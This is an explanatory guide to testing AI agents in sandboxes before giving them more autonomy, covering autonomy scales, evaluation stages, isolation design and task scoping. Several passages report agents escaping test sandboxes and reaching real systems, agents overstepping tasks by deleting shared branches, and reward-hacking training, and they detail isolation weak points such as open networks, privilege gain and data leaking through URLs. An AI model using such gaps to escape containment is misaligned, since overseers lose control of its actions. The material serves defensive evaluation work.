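# Testing AI agents in sandboxes before giving them more autonomy

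## What is a sandbox test of an AI agent, and what is a higher level of autonomy?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading their output. A sandbox test runs the agent in an isolated environment, where its actions have limited reach and leave a record, before anyone gives it access to real accounts, files or customers. This precaution is needed because an agent that misreads a request may delete a file or pay out money before anyone notices, whereas a person may catch a chatbot's wrong answer before it does harm.

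Both ideas are older than language models. In computer security, a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, *AI Sandboxes*, 2026). Graded scales of autonomy go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from there through the levels of driving automation to the scales that researchers now propose for AI agents.

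### One refund, step by step

An online shop's support office might use an agent to handle refund requests. This example is based on one in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and a clerk assigns the ticket to the agent. The agent's model receives the ticket, some instructions and a list of tools. It then writes a text request to call the identity-check tool with the customer's number.

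The model can do nothing more than that by itself. A second piece of software, the harness, reads the request, runs the identity check and returns the result. This loop of requests and results then repeats. The model requests the order record and gets it, requests a refund of $60 and gets a confirmation number, requests an email to the customer, and finishes with a message that the case is closed. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so for testing purposes the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

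The agent's permissions are the tools, data, credentials and network connections it may use. Here they cover reading the order database, paying refunds of up to $100 and sending mail. The trace is the time-ordered record of the run. It contains the ticket, the model's written reasoning, each tool call and its result, and each change to the database. A tester also needs the final state of the systems, including the payment records, because the agent's closing message can report a refund that was never made.

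Every effect on the shop passes through a tool call, so the developer can choose where each call goes. The refund request can go to the real payment service or to a copy that holds invented customers and moves no money. A developer who redirects all the calls to copies, closes the other routes out, and keeps the trace has built a sandbox. Inspect, the open-source testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), follows this pattern. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the model runs outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends in only the commands the model requests.

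### Five roles for the clerk

The agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a person has to step in, is a separate choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and defines five levels by the role left to the user, who is whoever made the initial request. In the shop, the user is the clerk, and the scale does not cover the customer. The paper gives the example of a research assistant that keeps the same model and tools at all five levels. The refund agent can be described at each level in the same way.

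| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the broken lamp | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Looks up the order or drafts a reply when the clerk asks | Runs the case and makes every decision |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and carries out its share, while the clerk judges the photo of the damage | Edits the plan, swaps tasks, takes over at any moment |
| 3. Consultant | Runs the case and asks the clerk how the shop treats damage in transit | Answers, pauses the agent, asks for changes |
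| 4. Approver | Runs the case and stops only at a blocker or at an action on a list, such as a refund above $50 | Says yes or no, supplies a missing password |
| 5. Observer | Resolves the ticket and goes on to the next | Reads the log, pulls an emergency off-switch |

The third and fourth levels are easy to confuse. At the third, a consultant gets an open question, such as how much this customer should receive, while at the fourth, an approver gets a finished decision, such as $60, and can confirm or refuse it.

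Level 4 also covers a wide range of autonomy. It includes an agent that seeks approval for every refund and one that seeks it once in a thousand tickets. In an illustrative snapshot that OpenAI published for its coding agent, Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions went beyond the agent's limits and needed approval. With a person approving, the user would receive 720 requests. With a second AI model reviewing them, three ended in a question to the user. Both arrangements seem to fit the approver's role, though the first asks the user 240 times as often. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides this range into separate levels. Its level A2 requires approval before any consequential action, and its A3 lets the agent act alone within a bounded authority. A shop deciding whether small refunds still need a clerk is choosing between these two levels.

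### Autonomy, permissions and capability

If the shop drops the rule that the clerk confirms refunds above $50, but keeps the same model, tools and $100 ceiling, only the agent's autonomy increases. The shop can do this by changing one setting. If it instead raises the ceiling to $1,000 and the clerk still confirms every refund above $50, the agent has broader permissions but no more autonomy. Switching to a stronger model under the old rules changes only the agent's capability.

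Feng and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that can only call a calculator and does large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised. It has high autonomy but almost no reach. OpenAI's Codex controls the two separately. *Agent approvals & security* explains that the "sandbox mode" sets what the agent can technically do, and the "approval policy" sets when it must ask for approval. A user can combine read-only access with a policy of never asking, so that the agent runs without interruption but can't change anything.

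The three influence one another, since people tend to give more autonomy to a system that works well. But usage data suggest that autonomy also rises for reasons other than new models. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out. These data cover one company's product, and running time is a rough proxy for autonomy because a faster model finishes sooner. Still, they fit the view that people grant autonomy through their habits and the settings they choose.

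Sometimes the developer changes the default setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how, from August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead of the user. The change did not give the model any new skills or tools.

The same announcement reports that users approved 97% of individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the 97% doesn't prove inattention, but the difference suggests that people examine a plan more closely than a request late in a long series. This complicates any scale based on the user's role. If the clerk confirms two hundred refunds a day by reflex, the shop's agent is nominally at level 4 but in practice close to level 5.

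Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cut the subject differently. They rate an agent on four dimensions:

- autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction;
- efficacy, how far it can perceive and change its environment;
- goal complexity, from a single direct aim up to many subgoals that the agent must balance and sequence;
- generality, the range of tasks it can handle.

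The Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get a 3 for autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5. AlphaGo gets a 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game of Go, while Claude gets a 3.

Efficacy is the useful addition here, because it depends on where the agent operates as well as on what it can do. In their matrix, an agent with intermediate powers scores 2 in a simulated environment and 4 in a physical one. In a sandbox test, the shop can therefore run its agent at level 5 on invented customers while its efficacy stays low. The scheme fits office software a little awkwardly, though, because its environments are simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent reaches the world through human intermediaries. A refund sent through a payment service with no human in between is none of these. Efficacy also combines permissions and capability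 in one number, and a tester will usually want to vary them one at a time.

Both papers allow for full autonomy under containment, but on different conditions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of a level 5 agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment such as a sandbox. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel require containment and also that the system's capabilities be robustly aligned and significantly limited.

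### Benchmarks, simulators and regulatory sandboxes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring, made for comparing systems. It may well run inside a sandbox, but the score gives less information than the record of the agent's actions. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

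A simulator imitates part of the world, for instance by using a second model to play the annoyed owner of the lamp. It can be one component of a sandbox, but it doesn't have to include a barrier around the agent or produce a record fit for review.

A regulatory sandbox, such as those under the EU's AI Act, is a legal arrangement in which an authority supervises a limited trial of a product. Singh and colleagues warn against mistaking participation in one for technical validation.

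"Sandbox" can also refer to a standing limit on what an agent may do while it works on a real project, as in Codex. This use causes confusion because such a sandbox restricts permissions but doesn't test the agent. Singh and colleagues use the term more broadly to include supervised trials in the real world, provided these have a boundary, monitoring, means of intervention and preserved evidence. The narrower sense of an isolated test environment is the relevant one for deciding, before an agent gets real access, what it should be allowed to do.

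### What "sandbox-first" commits a developer to

A developer who works sandbox-first runs the agent in isolation, with copies of the tools it will have and at the level of autonomy it is meant to reach, and has somebody examine the traces before removing the real approvals. If a clerk instead confirms every refund during a month of trials, the developer learns what the agent proposes to a clerk, but little about the mistakes that build up when nobody corrects it. The developer also needs a working copy of the payment service, believable simulated customers, and the willingness to hold the agent back after a bad result.

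It leaves open how much we can conclude from a good result. Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for the claim: in a given sandbox, under stated assumptions and with a stated way of measuring, the system showed property *P* over the scenarios run, and this supports a deployment claim *D* only as far as the assumptions justify it. For the refund agent, *P* might be that it never paid a refund before checking the customer's identity in 400 test tickets, and *D* that it won't do so with real customers.

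Six kinds of assumption lie between the two. Applied to the shop, they come out roughly as follows:

- **Fidelity:** the copied payment service stalls and declines cards the way the real one does.
- **Coverage:** the 400 tickets include a fraudster, and a customer who hides instructions to the agent in a complaint.
- **Observability:** the trace caught everything that bears on the claim.
- **Containment:** no test payment could have gone out for real.
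- **Transfer:** what the agent did with invented customers carries over to real ones.
- **Governance:** a named person reads the traces, and the reading enters the decision.

Singh and colleagues add a weakest-link rule, under which the deployment claim can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If the real payment service times out every Friday but the copied one never does, another thousand flawless tickets don't strengthen the claim, because they don't test what the agent does when a payment stalls halfway, which is when it might pay twice.

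The phrase also doesn't specify how long a result lasts. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, each for one set of technical specifications and one environment. A new tool or setting can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it, though Feng and colleagues expect minor updates to be approved faster. If the shop gives its agent a store-credit tool the week after the test, it would have to renew the certificate.

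## Why test in a sandbox before giving an agent more autonomy?

The argument for testing in a sandbox first has four premises:

1. Before testing, nobody knows well enough what the agent can do or what it tends to do.
2. Some of its actions are irreversible.
3. At low autonomy a person can catch an error by refusing to approve it, and at high autonomy that check goes away.
4. In a sandbox, errors cost little, and a tester can repeat them and provoke them.

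In practice each of these holds only with qualifications, and the qualifications show when a developer would do better to start some other way.

### Testing the premises

The developer of an agent supplies a goal and some tools, and the model chooses the steps. UK AISI built its sandboxing toolkit partly because evaluators find it hard to predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue aims of its own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes how an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. An operator who had read only the agent's list of permissions would probably not have predicted this. But the agencies also warn that unpredictable behaviour makes it hard to assess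 the risks fully before deployment. That applies to sandbox tests too, which reduce the developer's uncertainty but don't eliminate it.

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that nothing can "unfilter" a deleted file or a completed payment. Such actions seem rare. Anthropic found that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls, often with little context.

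Irreversible actions are hard to recognise in advance, so requiring approval for those few actions isn't a reliable substitute for a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant took another customer off a waiting list, which few developers would have listed as an irreversible action, and then couldn't put them back.

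The premise about approval is the weakest of the four as stated. People who approve actions by reflex miss errors even when an agent has little autonomy, and human checks can continue when it has a lot. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around models, describes two other common arrangements: a person reviews the results afterwards, or the agent stops and asks when it encounters a risk signal such as sensitive data. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although the experienced users also let it run without approval more often.

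So people seem to move from vetoing actions beforehand to stepping in partway. Stepping in can correct a long programming job that has gone off course, but not a refund that has already gone out. A narrower version of the premise therefore still holds. High autonomy removes the check before the action, which is the only check that helps when the action is irreversible.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that automatically generates safety tests for agents, gives the usual reasons for using simulated environments: the tester can control the relevant variables, reproduce a run, and more easily tell what caused a failure. For example, the shop's developer can make the payment service stall, see what the refund agent does, restore the database, change one instruction, and run the same ticket again.

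### A one-in-200 error

The value of sandbox testing depends on the numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose the refund agent deletes the customer's whole account on one ticket in 200, and each deletion costs the shop $3,000 to fix. The sandbox costs $4,000 to build, 1,000 test runs cost $1 each, and deleting a fictional customer's account there costs nothing.

If an error occurs in 0.5% of runs, a developer who does 1,000 independent runs has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995^1,000) of seeing it at least once, and will see it five times on average.

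In live use, the agent deletes its first account on average at the 200th ticket, which is the second day if the shop handles 100 tickets a day. If nobody notices until a customer complains ten days later, the agent will have handled another 1,000 tickets and deleted about five more accounts. Six deletions cost $18,000.

| Route | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Live, error noticed after ten days | $18,000 |
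| Live, error noticed at once | $3,000 |
| Sandbox first, and the sandbox reproduces the error | about $5,100 |
| Sandbox first, with a 50% chance that it can reproduce the error | about $14,100 |

The sandbox rows include the harm from errors that the test misses and the shop notices after ten days. They also assume that somebody recognises the error in the traces and fixes it.

On these numbers, the sandbox is a good investment if errors stay hidden for a while or if a single error is very expensive, but not if the shop would notice the first deletion immediately. With a $300,000 error, finding it in live use costs far more than the sandbox, even if the shop notices it instantly. To break even against the ten-day case, the sandbox must have at least a 28% chance of reproducing the error.

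Testers need far fewer runs to find an error if they provoke it. Suppose the deletions happen only when a payment stalls, one payment in 100 stalls, and the agent mishandles half of those. A tester who stalls every payment has a 99.9% chance of seeing the error within ten runs. In the live shop, it would take about 1,000 tickets to get ten stalled payments. This only helps if the tester thinks of stalling payments.

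### Why testers switch safeguards off

The shop wants to know how its agent will behave in use, so it should test with all the usual safeguards on. A laboratory testing for dangerous capabilities wants to know the most the model could do. If the model refuses to write a program that breaks into a server, the tester learns that the refusal worked on that request, but not whether the model could have written the program for somebody who found a way around the refusal.

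Testers therefore often lower the safeguards on purpose. OpenAI (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK institute disabled the classifiers that normally screen OpenAI's model for misuse in hacking. The institute also gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

Removing the model's refusals and the classifiers made the test more informative, but it also removed safeguards that would ordinarily help protect other people's computers. That left the sandbox to block actions those safeguards might have stopped. In several tests in 2026, the sandbox failed to contain the agents, and they reached real systems. UK AISI's rule is that a more capable model or a higher-stakes evaluation needs a more secure sandbox. Lowered safeguards are a reason to apply this rule strictly.

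### The stages of evaluation

Singh and colleagues arrange evaluation as a series of stages. Each stage drops an assumption that the previous one relied on, but adds a new risk. They wrote mainly about robots and industrial systems, so their sequence includes a stage with real hardware, which a refund agent can skip. The other stages apply fairly well to the shop.

| Stage | Assumption it relaxes | In the shop | New risk |
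|---|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | None yet: inputs and scoring are fixed | Old tickets with known right answers | Little direct harm, but feedback stays untested |
| Simulation | The agent's actions don't affect what it sees next | A simulated customer replies and argues | The simulation is wrong |
| Real software in a modelled environment | The surrounding software works as designed | The shop's actual refund code, with invented customers | Test traffic leaks onto a real network |
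| Supervised trial | The modelled conditions match the real ones | Real tickets, a low refund ceiling, a clerk watching | Harm to real customers and their privacy |
| Continuous monitoring | Conditions stay as they were | Normal service, with a watch for changes | Lasting exposure of data, and harm if repairs come late |

Later stages don't replace earlier ones, because a month of supervised live tickets may never include a fraudster whose payment also stalls, while a simulation can include one every day. Singh and colleagues ask developers to state at each hand-over which new assumption they are testing and which controls they have added to limit the consequences.

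The agent's autonomy drops when it moves from simulation to real customers. In simulation the shop can run the agent with no approvals. The shop brings approvals back when real customers come in, then removes them gradually. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes the same pattern for its future work, which would add tool failures to the simulator, move selected scenarios to rehearsal copies of real applications, and only then try limited live work, with human approval for actions that could have serious consequences.

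Ruan and colleagues published ToolEmu, an early attempt at the simulation stage, in 2023. Building working copies of dozens of tools was slow, so they had a language model, GPT-4, simulate the tools instead. When the agent called a banking tool, for instance, GPT-4 wrote a plausible reply. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a later study that used ToolEmu, lists smart locks, patient records and traffic control among the other emulated tools. ToolEmu's test instructions were often ambiguous or left out a safety constraint, as real requests do. An adversarial version of the emulator also set up situations likely to make the agent fail.

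According to Li and colleagues, even the safest agent in the ToolEmu study failed in 23.9% of cases, and 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified held up as real-world risks. The method was therefore useful for identifying possible risks, but roughly three in ten of the failures it flagged were false alarms. Later test suites moved towards real software. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) runs its 356 tasks with real tools inside a container, a walled-off environment on the test machine. When an agent deletes a file there, the file is actually deleted, so testers don't have to rely on a model's description of what happened.

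### Objections

Sandboxes can reveal many errors without being very realistic. An agent that pays refunds before checking identities will probably do so even when the customer is a crude imitation. Still, lack of realism is many people's first complaint about sandboxes, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* acknowledges that simulated environments can't fully reproduce ambiguity, unreliable tools, or the tension between finishing a task and respecting a safety limit. This is a good reason to go on to the later stages, but a weaker reason to skip the early ones. Researchers have begun to measure how large the gap between sandboxes and real use is in practice.

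False confidence seems a more serious concern. An error that affects one ticket in 20,000 has a 95% chance of not appearing in 1,000 ordinary runs, and a manager who sees no failures may then remove approvals that would have caught it. Results also depend on the choice of test. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An agent may also behave better because it recognises the test. The best response is to treat failures and clean records differently, because a failure in the sandbox gives the developer something definite to investigate, while a clean record supports only a narrow claim about the conditions tested.

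Testing also delays useful work. Anthropic argues that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, and if that's right, waiting can mean lost savings. If the refund agent would save the shop $500 a day and the sandbox takes three weeks to build, the shop loses $10,500 in savings, which offsets most of the sandbox's advantage in the ten-day case. But the shop can still use the agent to draft refunds, with a clerk approving each one, while the developer tests the version that will run alone.

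The objection that sandboxes are themselves dangerous has become harder to dismiss since the incidents of 2026. A capable model with lowered safeguards and a task that rewards breaking in can do more damage from a poorly isolated sandbox than the finished product would in ordinary use. A laboratory without strong isolation should therefore postpone the most dangerous capability tests. The shop's agent, by contrast, keeps its safeguards and has no reason to attack anything. The most likely accident there is mundane, such as a test payment reaching the real bank because somebody copied the wrong password into the sandbox.

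### When to start live instead

In a shadow run, the agent works on real inputs, but the harness records its proposed actions without carrying them out. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which offers smaller companies a 90-day plan for a first agent, calls this "the most important discipline". A shadow run can expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, needless escalations, and corrections that employees have been making without telling anyone. A developer who invents test customers would miss much of this, because made-up data are usually too tidy.

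Shadow runs are the better starting point when the main doubt is whether the agent can understand its inputs, such as the shop's old order records or real customers' messages. They are poor at showing what happens after an action. If the agent proposes a refund and the harness doesn't pay it, the agent never encounters a stalled payment, so the developer can't see whether it would pay twice. The developer can fake a reply from the payment service, but this is already the beginning of a sandbox.

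Starting live with narrow permissions has real consequences, but small ones. The shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to $5 on its own and raise the limit as the agent's record improves. This works best when errors do little harm, show up quickly and are easy to reverse, and when the real environment would be expensive to copy. Sorting tickets into queues is a good candidate because a clerk who gets the wrong ticket notices within the hour and moves it. *The Integrator Advantage* includes ticket routing among the tasks that a company can automate once it has auditing and escalation in place, but lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid.

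Narrow permissions limit the size of each error but not the number, and a thousand wrong $5 refunds cost $5,000. They also keep testers from seeing some of the behaviour that matters later, since an agent with a $5 ceiling can't show how it would handle a $100 claim from a fraudster. The people harmed by the mistakes may have had no say in the trial, like the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

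A shop that can run both methods can use shadow runs to improve its sandbox tests. Two weeks of shadow runs would collect the strange tickets that no developer would have invented. The shop can remove the customers' names and details and put those tickets into the sandbox, where the agent can act on them and the tester can make the payment service stall as often as they like.

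## How is a sandbox for testing agents built?

Building a sandbox mostly means deciding where each piece of software runs and what it can access from there. The developer then has to provide something that responds to the agent's tool calls, and write tasks that the agent can finish inside the sandbox.

### Where each part runs

UK AISI has helped other testing organisations, including the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research, adopt the sandboxes it built for Inspect, so Inspect is a useful design to start from. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, while the Inspect harness runs on the tester's machine and sends commands into the sandbox.

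To list the files in a folder, for example, the model writes a request to call a file-listing tool. Inspect runs the tool's code in its own process, outside the sandbox. That code sends a single command to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the list of files. Inspect then passes the list to the model.

AISI's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Inspect's sandboxes, explains that only the work a tool explicitly hands over runs inside the sandbox. The rest of the tool's code runs with the harness. People often shorten this to "tool calls run in the sandbox", which is slightly wrong and can cause accidents. For example, Inspect's web search tool doesn't use the sandbox at all, so cutting the sandbox off from the internet doesn't stop the agent from searching the web.

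This matters a lot for the refund agent, which never runs commands and whose tools send requests to other services. If the shop's developer writes the refund tool in the ordinary way, its code will run in the harness and call the payment company directly, even if the container is perfectly sealed. The developer has to point the tool at a copy of the payment service and also restrict the harness's connections.

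Keeping the harness outside the sandbox makes it hard for the agent to edit the trace or the scoring, because neither is stored anywhere the agent can write. But the harness still has to read whatever text comes back from the sandbox, and UK AISI is considering the possibility that a future agent could use that text to attack Inspect's own code. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) addresses a similar risk in OpenAI's research systems by extending the company's stronger isolation rules to both the code a model writes and software the model could compromise through its outputs.

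### Three axes of isolation

UK AISI's sandboxing protocol describes isolation along three axes:

- **Tooling:** which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code.
- **Host:** how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on.
- **Network:** which outside systems the agent can reach, including the internet.

A tester can set each axis separately. The refund agent can't run code, so it needs little protection on the host axis, but it handles payments and email, so it needs a lot on the network axis. A programming agent that works on an invented project with no network connection needs nearly the opposite.

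The main choice on the host axis is how much the sandbox shares with the machine it runs on, especially whether it shares the kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every other program's access to memory, files and devices.

| Type | What it shares with the host | What it has of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | Files, a list of running programs, network settings |
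| Lightweight virtual machine (microVM) | The hardware, and the hypervisor that divides it up | A kernel and a few virtual devices |
| Full virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | A kernel, a complete operating system and a full set of virtual devices |

All the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in it can expose the host and the other containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent its own microVM for this reason. MicroVMs and full virtual machines share roughly the same things with the host, but a microVM starts faster, while a full virtual machine can reproduce an entire office computer, including one that runs Windows. UK AISI offers plugins for containers and for full virtual machines, and recommends full virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

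Testers can also strengthen a container without replacing it. In Hawk, METR's testing platform, containers that a task's author defines have "no kernel boundary" by default, according to the platform's documentation, *Sandbox Network Isolation*. A tester can add one by choosing a microVM or gVisor, a program that runs between the container and the real kernel and handles most requests itself.

Some weaknesses don't depend on the type of sandbox. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but not whether the latest security updates are installed. AISI warns testers not to rely on giving the agent an ordinary user account inside its container, because a capable model may obtain administrator rights there. A folder shared with the host can also undo the isolation. If the agent can write to that folder, it may be able to change the configuration of the next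 test, so Inspect blocks writable shared folders unless the tester overrides the rule.

### Network access and credentials

The usual rule is that a sandbox has no network connections until somebody lists the ones it needs. When Inspect writes the configuration for a Docker container, it switches the network off.

But a tester who supplies their own configuration file, perhaps to add a database, replaces Inspect's version completely, including the line that switches off the network. Docker's default setting then applies, which allows internet connections. The tester has to add the restriction back, and the task itself will look the same if they forget.

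METR's platform reduces this risk at its "strict" level, where the person who launches a batch of tests names the hosts that the sandboxes can reach. Hawk refuses to run a task that asks for internet access when the batch permits none. At the "standard" level, each task's configuration determines what its sandbox can reach. The strict level seems better when tasks come from many authors, because a careless line in one task can't open a connection.

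Limiting an agent to a list of permitted hosts doesn't fully isolate it. METR's platform sends permitted traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards or refuses each request. For most hosts on the list, the proxy lets the agent fetch pages but not upload files. METR points out that the address of a requested page can carry information out, and that a simple request may trigger an action on the host. The tester should therefore be able to say why the task needs even "read-only" access to one website.

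A sandbox should restrict the agent's access to credentials as well as its connections. In Hawk, the trusted harness makes all the calls to the model, using a short-lived token. The sandbox never holds the key to the model, and Hawk rejects a test configuration that contains one. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government's cyber security site published in November 2026, likewise recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. An agent may use a password it finds in its environment, and a short-lived credential limits how long it can do so.

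Anthropic combined several of these rules in August 2026, after its models reached real systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices. By default, every cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, the interface through which software sends it requests, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator should verify all this before each evaluation.

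In Inspect's design, the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model's API. The exception is agents whose harness has to run next to the files they work on, such as some coding agents.

Anthropic also admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI says it aims to ensure that one compromised program isn't enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. If the shop's developer leaves a real payment password in the sandbox in one set-up out of 100, and leaves a route to the real payment company open in one out of 100, both mistakes will occur together in only one set-up out of 10,000, provided they are independent. They often won't be, because a developer who copies the live configuration file in a hurry may bring over both the password and the open route. The second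 layer protects much better if a different person sets it or it sits in a different system.

### Limits and a fresh start

Resource limits keep a faulty run from using up the machine's resources or the budget. AISI's example configuration gives a container one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. Inspect also limits the text a command can return to 10 megabytes by default, and each file a tool can read to 100 megabytes.

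Limits on output size can distort a test. If a command returns too much text, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of it and report success. An agent that asks for every order since January may get an incomplete list with no warning, and a tester who reads the trace may blame the agent for overlooking an order it never saw.

Automatic retries are a worse problem for the refund agent. When a command takes too long, Inspect may run it again, up to twice, because container software is sometimes unreliable. Reading an order twice does no harm, but if the command pays a refund, the harness may pay the customer two or three times, which is the error the shop is testing for. AISI advises testers in its documentation to switch off retries for commands that have a different effect the second time.

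Each run should also start from the same state. Inspect creates a separate sandbox for every test case, even when all the cases share one configuration, and removes it afterwards unless the tester wants to examine it. METR also prevents the sandboxes of different test cases from communicating. Without this separation, one run could leave a half-finished refund or a note in the shop's database, and the next agent would start with the altered data. This would also make it harder to calculate reliably how many runs a tester needs to find a rare error, since such calculations usually assume independent runs.

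The software also has to stay constant. A container's build file often identifies a program's version by a general name, and the publisher can change which version that name refers to. Testers can avoid this by specifying the exact build, but they then have to update it by hand to get security fixes.

A fresh start is less realistic in one respect, because the agent in the real shop will work with a database that contains last month's errors, including some of its own. A tester can load the same messy copy of the database at the start of every run, which keeps the runs comparable. To find errors that build up over time, the tester can reset the database only after every fifty tickets.

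### Stand-ins for the outside world

An agent without a network connection still needs something to respond to its calls to outside services. Developers can use three main kinds of stand-in for these services, each unrealistic in a different way.

A mock service is a small program that imitates a real one. The shop's mock payment service accepts a refund request, checks the amount, and returns a confirmation number. It behaves the same way every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can stall on command. It also records payments, so the tester can check the agent's closing message against the record. But it contains only the behaviour its author thought of. If the real service sometimes returns a confirmation number and then cancels the payment an hour later, a mock written from the official documentation probably won't. Many payment companies also offer a test version of their own service,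 which is usually closer to the real one, but the sandbox then needs an outside connection. The address or password for the test version may also differ from the live one by only a few characters.

A sandbox can replace live browsing with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, describes "building an offline world" for models in development, some of which haven't yet completed their safety training. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these models now search and browse a cached copy of the web, and that OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until it has better safeguards. Anthropic had already cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations on October 9.

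A stored copy of web pages may lose very little when a task only requires reading. Unlike the live web, it also shows the same pages to two agents tested a month apart. But it can't contain everything an agent might look for, it goes out of date, and it can't respond to what the agent does. An agent can read a stored page about a hotel, but can't log in, fill in the booking form and find out that the last room has gone. To test an agent that makes bookings, the tester would have to combine the stored pages with a mock booking service.

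Constantin notes that OpenAI can't yet completely isolate even its offline test environments, because staff need some outside connections to run and monitor the tests. The aim is to let only trusted software use those connections, not the model's own code.

The third kind of stand-in is a language model that simulates the tools, as in the ToolEmu study. Anthropic used this method in 2026 to test a model it had deliberately trained in flawed environments that rewarded cheating. Another language model simulated every tool call while the model under test attacked what looked like company infrastructure. Because the infrastructure was simulated, no attack could reach a real machine, whereas working copies of those systems would have needed to be contained as well.

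When a model simulates the software an agent uses, its replies can be inconsistent. They may show a refund at step 4 and no refund at step 9, and the agent's resulting errors will look like its own failure. There is also no database behind the replies, so the tester can't compare the agent's account with a true final state. When a failure matters to a decision, the tester should rebuild that case with working software and see whether the failure happens again.

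### Tasks the agent can finish

The design of a task can make a sandbox less safe. An agent that can't complete its task by the intended route may look for another one, and a more persistent and inventive agent may look further. If a target machine has gone offline, for example, the agent may search for a working one. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to confirm before a run that every challenge is solvable in principle.

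Broken tasks are common even at a company that looks for them. When Anthropic froze and reviewed its training environments in the spring of 2026, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Flaws have worse consequences in training because the model can learn from them, but evaluation tasks are probably not much more reliable.

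Testers can check that each task is solvable by having a person or a script complete it once, using only the permitted tools. If they make something fail on purpose, the agent still needs a legitimate way to finish. For example, if the payment service stalls forever, a shop's agent can't pay a refund, but it could pass the ticket to a clerk with a note that the payment's status is unknown. Without that option, the shop would be testing what its agent does when every permitted action is useless, which is also interesting but requires a tighter sandbox.

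The second rule concerns scope, meaning the targets and actions the task permits. Anthropic asks evaluators to state the scope in every prompt and to phrase it as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

If evaluators tell an agent that it has no internet access but the network is open by accident, the agent may notice the connection and conclude that the internet it sees must be part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in the incidents it reported in July 2026, when Claude had internet access although evaluators had told it otherwise. An instruction not to go online remains valid whether or not the network is open. It also makes the trace easier to judge, since an agent that goes online anyway has plainly broken a rule.

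Scope instructions are a problem for ordinary products because the shop wants to test its agent with the same instructions it will have in service, and telling the agent to stay inside a test environment would change them. The best solution is probably to write limits that suit both the sandbox and real work. For example, "Refund only orders in the shop's database, and write only to the customer named on the ticket" is a sensible rule in service, and it also covers the likely accidents in the sandbox.

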